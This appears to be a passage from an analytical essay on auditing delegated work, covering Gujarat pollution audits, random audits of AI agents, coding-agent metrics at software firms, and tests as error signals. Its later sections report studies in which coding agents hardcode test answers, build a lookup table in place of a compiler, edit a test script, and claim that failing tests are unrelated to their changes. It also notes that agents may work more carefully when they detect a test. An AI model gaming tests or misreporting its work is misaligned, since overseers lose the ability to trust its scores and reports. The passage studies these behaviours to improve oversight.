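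The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties explain this fairly well. When its inspectors found a reading above ten times the limit, the regulator responded with a closure notice or a power cut more than 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Truthful reports raised the chance of detection for every polluter, but the penalty for moderate polluters was too small to make a cleaner plant worth the expense.

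The average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants audited under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants. The improvement in reporting is better supported than the drop in pollution.

### Why the four parts came as a package

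Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them one by one, and some would probably have failed alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the readings as before. At the old price, randomly assigned auditors would not have been paid enough to cover the cost of the work.

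There is some evidence on the separate parts, though not from random assignment. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution levels in auditors' reports jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, though something else may have changed at the same moment. Tentative evidence also suggests that a recent back-check made an audit firm more accurate at plants under the old system, where the firm had not expected a back-check.

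The bonus can't fully explain why auditors became more truthful. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant. The highest pay was only 17,500 rupees more than the lowest, so an auditor who considered only that year's money would still, on average, have gained by skipping the measurements. Auditors had also become more truthful in the first year, before the bonus existed. They probably feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate, and the higher fee gave them more to lose.

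This fits an earlier result that Duflo and colleagues cite. In Buenos Aires hospitals, Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption in purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. A principal who copies only the 20% back-check rate from Gujarat should therefore not expect the 80% reduction.

### Who checks the checker

An audit reveals the true quality of work to the principal only if the auditor looks and reports what he finds. The colleges that did the back-checks had less reason to cheat than the auditors, because they held a different class of certificate and so never had these plants as paying customers. Duflo and colleagues still warn that the results might fade over a longer period if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

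A further layer of checks would cost comparatively little, since repeating 5% of the back-checks would mean repeating only 1% of the auditors' readings. But the same doubt applies to whoever does it, so the chain must end with someone who would be harmed by a false answer. In Gujarat it ended with researchers who needed accurate numbers for their study, but a permanent scheme would need someone else.

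Even an honest back-check could not establish exactly what the auditor should have reported, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. A difference between two readings taken ten days apart proves little by itself, so the bonus formula averaged the differences over many readings. Averaging also let errors in opposite directions cancel. An auditor could in principle have offset a false low reading with a false high one, though few plants would have wanted the high one.

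### What a clean record proves

Suppose a principal audits 300 randomly chosen pieces of work and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)^300. This falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so the principal can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, after n audits with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

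A 1% limit on the failure rate is reassuring if a failure means a misspelt name, but it is too loose to rule out rare disasters. If one task in 10,000 ends in a serious loss, 300 random audits will find none 97% of the time, yet an agent that completes a million tasks will cause about a hundred such losses. The principal would need about 30,000 clean audits to lower the limit to one in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that an audit never misses a failure. If it misses half of them, the limit after 300 clean audits doubles to about 2%. The record covers only the period of the audits too, and a new version of the agent or a new kind of task starts a new one. (A principal who does find failures can use them to estimate the quality of all the work, which requires different methods.)

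### Random audits of AI agents

The deterrence condition applies almost directly to training. A developer can audit a random share of a model's attempts and subtract points for each fabrication found. Training favours whatever scores best on average, so if a fabricated result earns 3 extra points and the audit rate is 5%, the deduction must exceed 60 points. But if the audit misses some kinds of fabrication, training will favour them.

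Once training has ended, a penalty has no effect on the model unless the developer uses the audit results to train it further. A fundraiser, by contrast, may record a pledge honestly today because a callback might come tomorrow. Auditing a deployed model mainly gives the operator information she can use to repair the system, restrict it or stop using it.

It matters more whether the agent can tell an audit from ordinary use. The fundraising firm called donors back after the fundraiser had recorded the pledge, so she could not have detected the audit during the original call. An operator can do the same by randomly selecting finished work from the records. By contrast, a gold question (a task with a known answer that the principal mixes into real work) has to look genuine before the agent begins.

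In Gujarat, audit firms that worked under both systems knew which plants were subject to back-checks and reported more truthfully there. Plants in both groups also knew the dates of audit visits in advance, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that a plant could have run its filters or turned down its boilers for the day. An AI agent might similarly work more carefully when it notices signs of a test, such as invented customers or unusually tidy files. Training could unintentionally produce this behavior if careful work earned more reward only in settings that looked like tests.

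Selecting finished work does not help if the operator audits only what is easy to check. If she samples only short reports, the audit rate for long reports is zero, whatever the overall rate. The random sample has to include some of the work that is hardest to check.

Audits are more informative in one respect when the agents are copies of one model. A firm that audits each of 300 fundraisers once learns almost nothing about any single person, whereas 300 audits spread over copies of one model are all evidence about the same system. This holds only if the copies have similar instructions and tools and the sample covers the range of their tasks. If most of the audited work came from one customer, the firm would learn little about how the model handles the others.

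The drawback is that the copies are likely to share any fault. If each of 1,000 workers has an independent 1% chance of fabricating a certain kind of record, about ten of them will do it. If a model has a 1% chance of the same habit and a firm runs 1,000 copies, there is a 99% chance that none of them fabricates and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is ten in both cases, but only the copies can corrupt every such record at once. The fundraising firm could also rely to some extent on the employees whom the audit rate did not affect, whereas a firm that runs one model has no such mix.

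Shared faults also make another copy of the model a poor choice for the back-checks. In Gujarat, the back-checkers were independent because they had no customers to please. An AI checker also needs different blind spots from the model it checks, and the operator can test for this by having people repeat a random sample of its checks.

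## Software firms that count changes and failures after adopting coding agents

Programmers on a team usually propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which contain the edited lines, a title, and a short explanation. Automatic tests run on the pull request, and a colleague reviews it by reading it, commenting, and either approving it or asking for changes. Somebody then merges it, adding the edits to the main version of the program. If the change causes trouble later, a programmer can open a revert, a new pull request that undoes it.

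The site that hosts the code records all of these steps, so a software firm gets both signals without extra work. The number of merged pull requests measures throughput, and the number of reverts measures visible errors. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run programs to complete programming tasks, submit their work through the same process. This makes software firms the closest working example of a two-signal design applied to AI output.

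### Speed and instability

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, explicitly pairs the two signals. Its five metrics describe how a team deploys (puts into use) new versions of its software.

| Group | Metric | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Change lead time | Time from committing code to deploying it successfully |
| Throughput | Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a period |
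| Throughput | Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate intervention |
| Instability | Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix |
| Instability | Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and respond to an incident in production |

Both instability metrics are shares, whereas the penalty in the pay formula aN − bV depends on a count. When throughput is rising, the share can fall even as the count goes up. If a firm goes from 100 deployments a month to 200 and its change fail rate goes from 5% to 6%, failures rise from 5 to 12. If failures had risen only to 8, the rate would have fallen to 4%, and the firm would have looked more stable while its customers faced three more failures a month.

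The rise from 5% to 6% is a planning assumption, not a measurement. It comes from a sample calculator in DORA's *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to working out whether AI tools pay for themselves. According to InfoQ (2026), the calculator puts the cost of the extra downtime at $344,000.

DORA's annual *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people and found that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, a reversal from the year before, and higher instability. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, quotes DORA's explanation of its method. The researchers estimated how the answers of two people with the same traits, environment and processes would differ if one used AI more. They estimated that the heavier user would report greater personal effectiveness and better organisational performance, but also more instability.

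DORA writes that AI "increases" instability, but a comparison of survey answers can't establish that AI is the cause. Teams under pressure to ship may both adopt AI faster and deploy more recklessly. Still, a firm that watched both groups of metrics would have been warned, because some of the damage was visible.

That warning may already be a little out of date. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) drew on more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. Confident Commit is a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells the service that performs such runs. The success rate for builds of the main version had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken builds sooner, but most teams were not delivering faster. A successful build is weaker evidence than a month without failures in production, because it reflects only what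 the tests cover.

### A firm that set out to double its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a customer-support software company with several hundred engineers throughout its adoption of coding agents. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

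| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level. The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly.

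He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase was due to AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using the tools and kept growing as they used them more.

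The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Two stricter methods estimate the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues reply that these methods attribute growth caused by AI to general trends over time.

The researchers found little sign that developers gamed the public target by splitting one change into several. Pull requests grew longer, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The gain began when each developer started using AI, not when the target was announced. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of it. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, although this classification relies on titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

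### From code written to software used

He and colleagues acknowledge that none of these checks measures what the additional code accomplishes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed output into later stages of development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They counted commits, the small saved steps that make up a change. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

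The gains were much smaller for releases, the finished versions that developers publish. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They explain the gap by human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace the other. At 0.25, a standard production function with equal weights on AI effort A and human effort H is

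Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A and H both start at 1, output Y is also 1. If A then rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises to about 1.24. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are illustrative, but the example shows that nearly tripling one input can raise output by only about a quarter.

*Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, an article by the vendor Faros AI, reports a similar gap from the company's own research. Developers completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests with AI assistants, but their organisations' delivery metrics stayed flat.

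A firm that rewards throughput therefore has to decide which count to use as N. Suppose commits rise by 180% and finished output by only 24%, the figure in the example above. Output per commit then falls by more than half. If the firm keeps a reward per commit that was right before AI, it gives out 2.8 times as much reward for 1.24 times the output, even if nobody cheats.

### Review as the bottleneck

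People still have to read the code that agents write, and Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review capacity was already scarce in large organisations before agents arrived. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, reached $856 per developer per month, which is less than $20 per pull request. The company could buy more code at that price, but doing so wouldn't give its reviewers more time to read it.

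The firm made up the difference mainly with AI reviewers and approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds, even though their share in the table fell from 39% to 21%. The number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The company was doing more careful review in total than before, but it was also merging far more code that no one had looked at, except possibly its author.

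Averages also hid this. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours. That threshold later fell, but for pull requests that received a written human comment it was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through the slow queue. Change lead time is one of DORA's throughput metrics, so a firm can improve its throughput signal by removing a check that helps produce its failure signal.

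When people at this company did review AI-labelled changes, the time from first review to merge was about 20% longer than for other changes of similar size by the same author. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in open-source projects, where agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's.

A fast merge can mean that the change was simple, that it was good, or that nobody looked closely. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) examined changes meant to make programs run faster. Among accepted changes, the median agent change merged in 5 hours and the median human change in 19. But projects accepted 54% of the agents' changes, compared with 73% of the human ones, so maintainers may have quickly merged the agents' easy changes and not accepted the rest.

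Two papers also measure directly how often changes go unreviewed. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had made together with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less missing review in a dataset of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. About 80% of changes without traceable AI use had a human review throughout the period, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific users probably account for it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including those written without AI.

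### What flat reverts can and cannot show

If reviewers were catching serious faults, less review should have let more of them through and caused more reverts. It didn't, and there are several possible reasons. Suppose that each 100 pull requests contain f faults, that review catches a share c of them before merging, and that a share s of the rest ends in a revert. Then

reverts per 100 pull requests = f × (1 − c) × s.

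The firm observes only the product. In the invented cases below, it comes to about 2.1 every time.

| | Before | Fewer people notice faults | Code improves | AI review replaces human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults written (f) | 10 | 10 | 8.2 | 10 |
| Share caught in review (c) | 30% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Share of the rest reverted (s) | 30% | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Reverts | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
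| Faults left in the program | 4.9 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The second column is the worrying one. It requires c and s to fall together, which is unlikely unless they share a cause. Less reading of colleagues' code could lower both, because a programmer who has read the code can more easily recognise later that it is behaving wrongly.

Review may also never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. If the share it caught, c, was only 5% before, halving it would raise reverts by less than 3%, which nobody would notice. We could then learn very little from flat reverts about the value of review, which may lie elsewhere, such as in keeping the code understandable.

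Flat reverts are evidence against a large, sudden decline in quality. For f to double without reverts rising, the chance that a fault ends in a revert would have had to halve at the same time. He and colleagues similarly report no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out undetected defects, production incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

Harm can increase even if the revert rate stays constant. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, a program that gained 4.9 lasting faults a month would gain about 15, unless the firm also found and repaired more of them. The extra features may be valuable enough to justify the extra faults, but we can't tell from the revert rate.

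A team can also repair a fault with another change instead of undoing the original, and AI makes such repairs easier. Each repair is another merged pull request, so under a target for merged pull requests, a faulty change and its repair count for more than one correct change. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times and reverts to 1.4 times. The growth in bug fixes could mean that developers are introducing more faults or clearing a backlog of old ones.

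He and colleagues tried to separate the two. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store that holds a project's code) than after merging other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the author was busier rather than that the change was worse. The test is reasonable but coarse, since the researchers couldn't see whether the fix touched the same files as the change.

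### Damage that leads to no revert

Counting failures misses some of the harm from bad code, because a tangled program may work correctly and still make every later change slower. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier study led by He, looked for this effect in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor.

The researchers measured code complexity, roughly how hard the code's structure is to follow, and the number of warnings from static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. Projects that adopted Cursor had code that was 9% more complex than code in projects developing in a similar way without it. Cursor had no significant direct effect on warnings. They rose mainly because the programs grew, which happens sooner when code is added faster.

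Both kinds of debt slowed later work. The study estimates that adoption multiplied the lines added by 1.84, and that a threefold rise in complexity would cancel this gain. If the same proportional relationship holds for smaller rises, a 9% rise reduces later speed by about 5%. The direct damage is therefore modest, and the larger concern is what accumulates as the program grows. These results come from tools of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write simpler code or more of it.

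Code complexity would be a useful third signal because a program can compute it easily and it rises before development slows. If a firm made it a target, the score would soon become less reliable, since an agent can lower it by splitting a function into pieces that are no easier to understand.

### The case for sound code

Good numbers can reflect good work rather than hidden trouble. At the company in question, AI-labelled changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. When reviewers look longer and ask more questions without requesting more corrections, the code may be good.

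The AI reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests and don't get tired, may also be catching faults that people used to catch. People who approve changes without comment may have learned which ones need little attention. In a controlled experiment, developers who later maintained code written with AI help had no more difficulty than those who maintained code written without it.

Some evidence from outside the company supports this. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents with matched human ones. The odds that agents' code contained a security smell, a pattern that often indicates a vulnerability, were 0.63 times the odds for human code. For instance, people more often left passwords or keys in the code. Revert rates varied by agent, so "AI code" is too broad a category for a firm deciding which agent to trust. Devin's rate was 14.5%, against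 about 11.5% for people.

Goodhart's law also gives less reason to distrust the flat revert figure, because developers had no special reason to avoid reverts. The company's target covered only merged pull requests, and He and colleagues describe no penalty for reverts. The researchers paired the two signals themselves, much as the inspectors in the Chinese factories measured quality without the workers' knowledge. If the company now added a revert target, the same figure would be weaker evidence.

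I think it most likely that the code is mostly sound, automated checks do part of the work reviewers used to do, and some damage that builds slowly goes uncounted.

### Who made the error, and when it surfaces

In software, a company delegates to a developer, who delegates to a coding agent. For the developer, errors that are noticed quickly are largely separable from those that aren't, since a broken login page brings complaints within minutes and a clumsy design may bring none for years. The two kinds may be separable for the agent too, if its training rewarded passing tests.

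Errors are hard to trace even with detailed records. A revert appears under the name of whoever opened it, who may not have made the mistake. He and colleagues report that adopting AI did not increase the share of a developer's pull requests that were reverts, but that counts changes the developer undid, whoever made them. AI-labelled pull requests were also much less likely to be reverts, but this does not measure how often they were later reverted. The label itself is uncertain, since 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the company's two main AI tools had opened at least one pull request labelled as AI-made.

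Faults that appear quickly are more likely to be counted than slow ones, which matter most. The share of AI-labelled changes rose most steeply after Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so much of the AI code was less than six months old. Three new models came out during the study, so by the time a slow fault appears, the firm may be using a different model from the one that wrote the code.

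Developers could raise the count of changes by splitting them, or lower the count of reverts by repairing faults without a revert. The checks on size make splitting unlikely here. Repairing without a revert can happen without bad intent, because a quick repair is often the sensible response. DORA's definitions handle this better than a count of reverts does, because they also count an urgent fix in production towards instability.

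### An audit the firm could afford

He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for review coverage and depth as well as throughput, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track which code people no longer read. These steps would protect the review process, but they would not measure how many faults it misses.

To check whether code quality had changed, the firm could draw random samples of merged pull requests from before and after it adopted coding agents, remove the labels and names, and have the same engineers review both samples with equal care. It would need about 680 pull requests from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fault rates of 10% and 15%. At an hour each, the reviews would take around 1,400 hours, which is less than one engineer's working year. The engineers would miss some faults, and they might recognise an AI's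 style. But if they missed about the same share of faults in both samples, the comparison would still show whether quality had changed, which the firm can't tell from its count of 196,212 pull requests and its flat revert rate.

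## Tests as the error signal for coding agents

A firm that counts reverts learns of a fault only after someone notices it in merged code. Automatic tests can report a fault within minutes, before anyone merges the change. Test results are often the only error signal in the training of coding agents and in coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Here, finished tasks count as throughput and failed tests as visible errors.

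### How test results become a score

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its problems from reported bugs that programmers have already fixed in open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, as a maintainer of the project would. The model writes its own change, and a grading program runs two sets of tests on the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the original fix, so they check the new behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit for a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the share of problems it gets credit for.

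A developer can use the same result as a reward in training, for example by giving 1 to attempts that pass every test and 0 to the rest. This combines the two signals into one number. An attempt that never finishes the task and one that finishes it with a small visible fault both get 0, while an attempt whose fault no test catches gets 1.

Suppose a correct solution fails the tests with probability q and an incorrect one passes them with probability m. If a share r of an agent's solutions is correct, its expected score is

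S = r(1 − q) + (1 − r)m = m + r(1 − q − m).

If tests reject a fraction q of correct solutions and accept a fraction m of incorrect ones, the pass rate for correct solutions is higher by 1 − q − m. This margin is 1 for perfect tests. With q = 0.2 and m = 0.4, it is 0.4, so an agent that raises its share of correct solutions from 50% to 60% raises its test score only from 60% to 64%.

The agent can also raise its score by getting more incorrect work past the tests, which increases m. How easily it can do this depends largely on whether it can see the tests.

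### Tests the agent can see

An agent that can read the tests can work out which faults they would expose, so its errors are separable. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of the code. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser (a program that reads structured text) of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents received a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. Held-back tests used the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a held-back test might run one query that does all three. The specification required such combinations, and a reference program passed both sets of tests.

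Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = s_visible − s_held-back,

where each s is the share of tests passed. All the models could reach nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their held-back scores differed widely. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. On tasks of under 10,000 lines the worst gap was 21 points, and on tasks of over 25,000 lines it reached 100, which means a program that passed every visible test and no held-back one. In one case the agent was supposed to write a compiler and produced 2,900 lines that looked up the test inputs in a table.

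The lookup table is plainly reward hacking, but the gap alone can't be used to distinguish hacking from honest failure. An agent that builds each feature properly but can't make them work together also has a positive gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill. The visible tests overstate the quality of the work in both cases. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because switching to a more capable model may fix a lack of skill, but that model may still exploit the tests.

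Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, looked for hacking more directly. They gave agents a folder containing the visible tests and the script that ran them, let the agents edit both, and had people review suspicious solutions. On 145 problems with sound tests, blatant hacking was rare. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers into its code on one problem, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so on three. Google's Gemini CLI never did, but it altered the test script once. Subtler cases are harder to classify. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes an agent that noticed which settings the visible tests of a date library used and wrote a special case for them.

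Gabor and colleagues also held back up to ten tests per problem, chosen at random from the same pool as the visible ones. These were of limited use. Some honest solutions failed a held-back test because they missed an unusual case, and three of Claude Code's solutions passed every test using shortcuts that would not work in general. A judge model that read the code was better at detecting such shortcuts. A random subset of the tests misses the same kinds of errors as the rest. *SpecBench*'s held-back tests could reveal more because they also differed in content from the visible ones.

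Held-back tests resemble the unannounced back-checks in Gujarat, but they become less independent with use. Even if an agent never sees the tests during an attempt, its reward depends on them, so over thousands of attempts training can favour whatever passes tests of that kind, including shortcuts. A developer who wants an independent measure therefore needs to keep some tests out of both the reward and the choice between versions of the model.

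### Tests the agent writes for itself

In everyday work, a new feature may have no tests until the agent writes them. The agent then partly determines which of its own errors will be detected.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' own tests with hidden ones. From the histories of 53 open-source repositories, the researchers reconstructed 73 features that programmers had built in 2 to 10 stages each, 263 stages in all. Ten agents each built every feature, one stage at a time. At each stage, the agent received a description of the required behaviour and the names and error messages its code should use, and it could run any checks it liked. When it stopped, the researchers ran hidden fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. They didn't tell the agent the results or correct its code, so the next stage started from whatever it had written. After the last stage, another set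 of hidden tests checked the whole feature.

The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on both measures, with 83.6% and 49.3%.

The agents ended 73.8% of all stages on a passing self-test. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents ended about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests on a passing self-test, and about 70% of the stages that failed them, a difference of only 7 percentage points. Such a signal still has some value under the informativeness principle, but a principal who accepts work because the agent's own tests passed does only slightly better than one who accepts everything.

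Self-tests were least reliable just after a failure. Among stages that ended on a passing self-test, 24.5% passed the hidden tests when the previous stage had failed, compared with 71.3% when it had passed. The agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so the main obstacle was finding the error rather than fixing it.

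These figures depend on labels that three language models assigned after reading the records of the agents' work. One of the three, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the agents tested, and most of the researchers work for Tencent. But a researcher who labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers agreed with 56 of 60 labels on whether the agent had noticed an earlier error.

Unnoticed errors spread to later work. Agents passed the fail-to-pass tests in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. About 57% of runs first failed in one of the first two stages and never recovered, while 13% first failed later. A principal who can do only one audit during the work should therefore probably do it early. She also needs to check the whole feature at the end, because a quarter of the runs that passed the hidden tests for the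 last stage failed the tests for the complete feature.

### Failed tests that the agent explains away

An agent may also stop while one of its own tests is still failing. This happened in 367 stages, and in 321 of them the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it started. It could have checked by running the same test on the code it started from, but it did so in only 23 of those cases.

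The explanation may often have been right, since 45.2% of the 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests. But about 201 stages failed the hidden tests, and the agents offered this explanation in all but 46 of the 367, so they must have offered it in at least 155 stages where the new code was wrong. The particular failure might still have been unrelated in some of these.

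The agent's tests exposed a possible error, but its explanation hid the error again, so a principal who reads only the agent's summary may never learn that there was anything to investigate. Here, a simple script can check the explanation by rerunning the failing test on the starting code whenever an agent claims that a failure was there before its changes.

Tests that pass because they contain the same mistake as the code are harder to deal with. An agent that misunderstands a requirement will usually write a test with the same misunderstanding. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's passing tests covered every requirement but the hidden tests failed. In 46, the first expectation that the code failed to meet was stated in or followed from the specifications, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code. In the larger group they drew these 60 from, most agents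 had misread a requirement, written faulty logic or missed a case.

### What agents find when they check a first solution

Agents may still benefit from checking their work, despite the weak results for self-tests. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. The agents attempted 89 tasks from the TerminalBench2.1 benchmark, three times each.

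The researchers used language models to find, in the record of each attempt, the point where the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh system and ran the benchmark's official tests. This showed whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it. The researchers could then compare the agent's conclusion with the test results and see whether it fixed the errors it found.

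| | Average across ten agents |
|---|---|
| Agent checked its complete solution | 99.53% |
| Solution was wrong when the check showed an error | 92.65% |
| Check showed an error when the solution was wrong | 61.43% |
| Check showed no error when the solution was correct | 90.25% |
| Solution was correct when the check showed no error | 51.52% |
| Agent repaired an error it had correctly detected | 49.36% |

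Error signals were therefore trustworthy, but almost four in ten wrong solutions produced no error signal. Agents differed most in repair, fixing between 24% and 76% of the errors they detected. Out of 100 wrong solutions, an average agent would detect about 61 and repair about 30.

Correct solutions passed the agent's check about 90% of the time and incorrect ones about 38%, a margin of roughly 0.52, compared with 0.07 in *FEATUREARC*. The tasks and agents differed, but timing probably explains part of the gap. Luo and colleagues looked at checks on the first complete solution, and Wang and colleagues at the last test before the agent stopped. By then an agent has usually fixed the errors its tests can find, leaving the ones they miss. A final pass is therefore weak evidence that the solution is correct, even though testing has improved it.

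The same reasoning may explain why failures were a more reliable signal in one study than in the other. An error found in a first check is usually real, but a failure that remains at the end may be either a real fault the agent could not fix or an old one it was right to leave alone.

The share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. A principal should therefore encourage agents to check their own work, but should treat these checks as part of the task and not as a substitute for oversight.

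Training can make agents better at checking solutions. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the smaller model on those checks and repairs. The share of tasks solved rose by 10 to 17 percentage points in the three models they tried. However, they kept only the examples whose final solution passed the official tests, so the method doesn't specifically train a model to look for faults that those tests miss.

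### Changes that pass the tests but not a review

Code can pass even hidden tests and still be code that a project's maintainers would not want. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review AI-written changes as they would in real life. The sample contained 296 changes from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the automated grader and 31 had failed it. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written a change.

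Reviewers disagree about what is good enough. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, much as a principal mixes gold questions into real work. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% received a corrected rate of 50%.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 problems and its results are close to the study's averages. The grader passes 56 of its changes, and maintainers would accept 21 of those, or 38%. The correction raises that share to 55%. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after the correction. Across all problems, the corrected acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, compared with 35 points without the correction.

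The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. A rate of 55% would raise the example's corrected figure from 55% to 69%, and a rate of 81% would lower it to 46%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other rejected changes broke code elsewhere or did not solve the reported problem, even though they passed every test. These functional failures are hidden errors in the strict sense. The style problems are closer to the slow damage that makes a program harder to change.

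METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after the first review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections, and newer models may also do better. But a principal who merges whatever passes the tests skips the review, and with it the revisions that a reviewer would have requested.

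### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them.

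In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a detail of the solution that the description did not. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a solution that fixes the fault with a differently named function fails before its behaviour is tested. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description left out. For one problem, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

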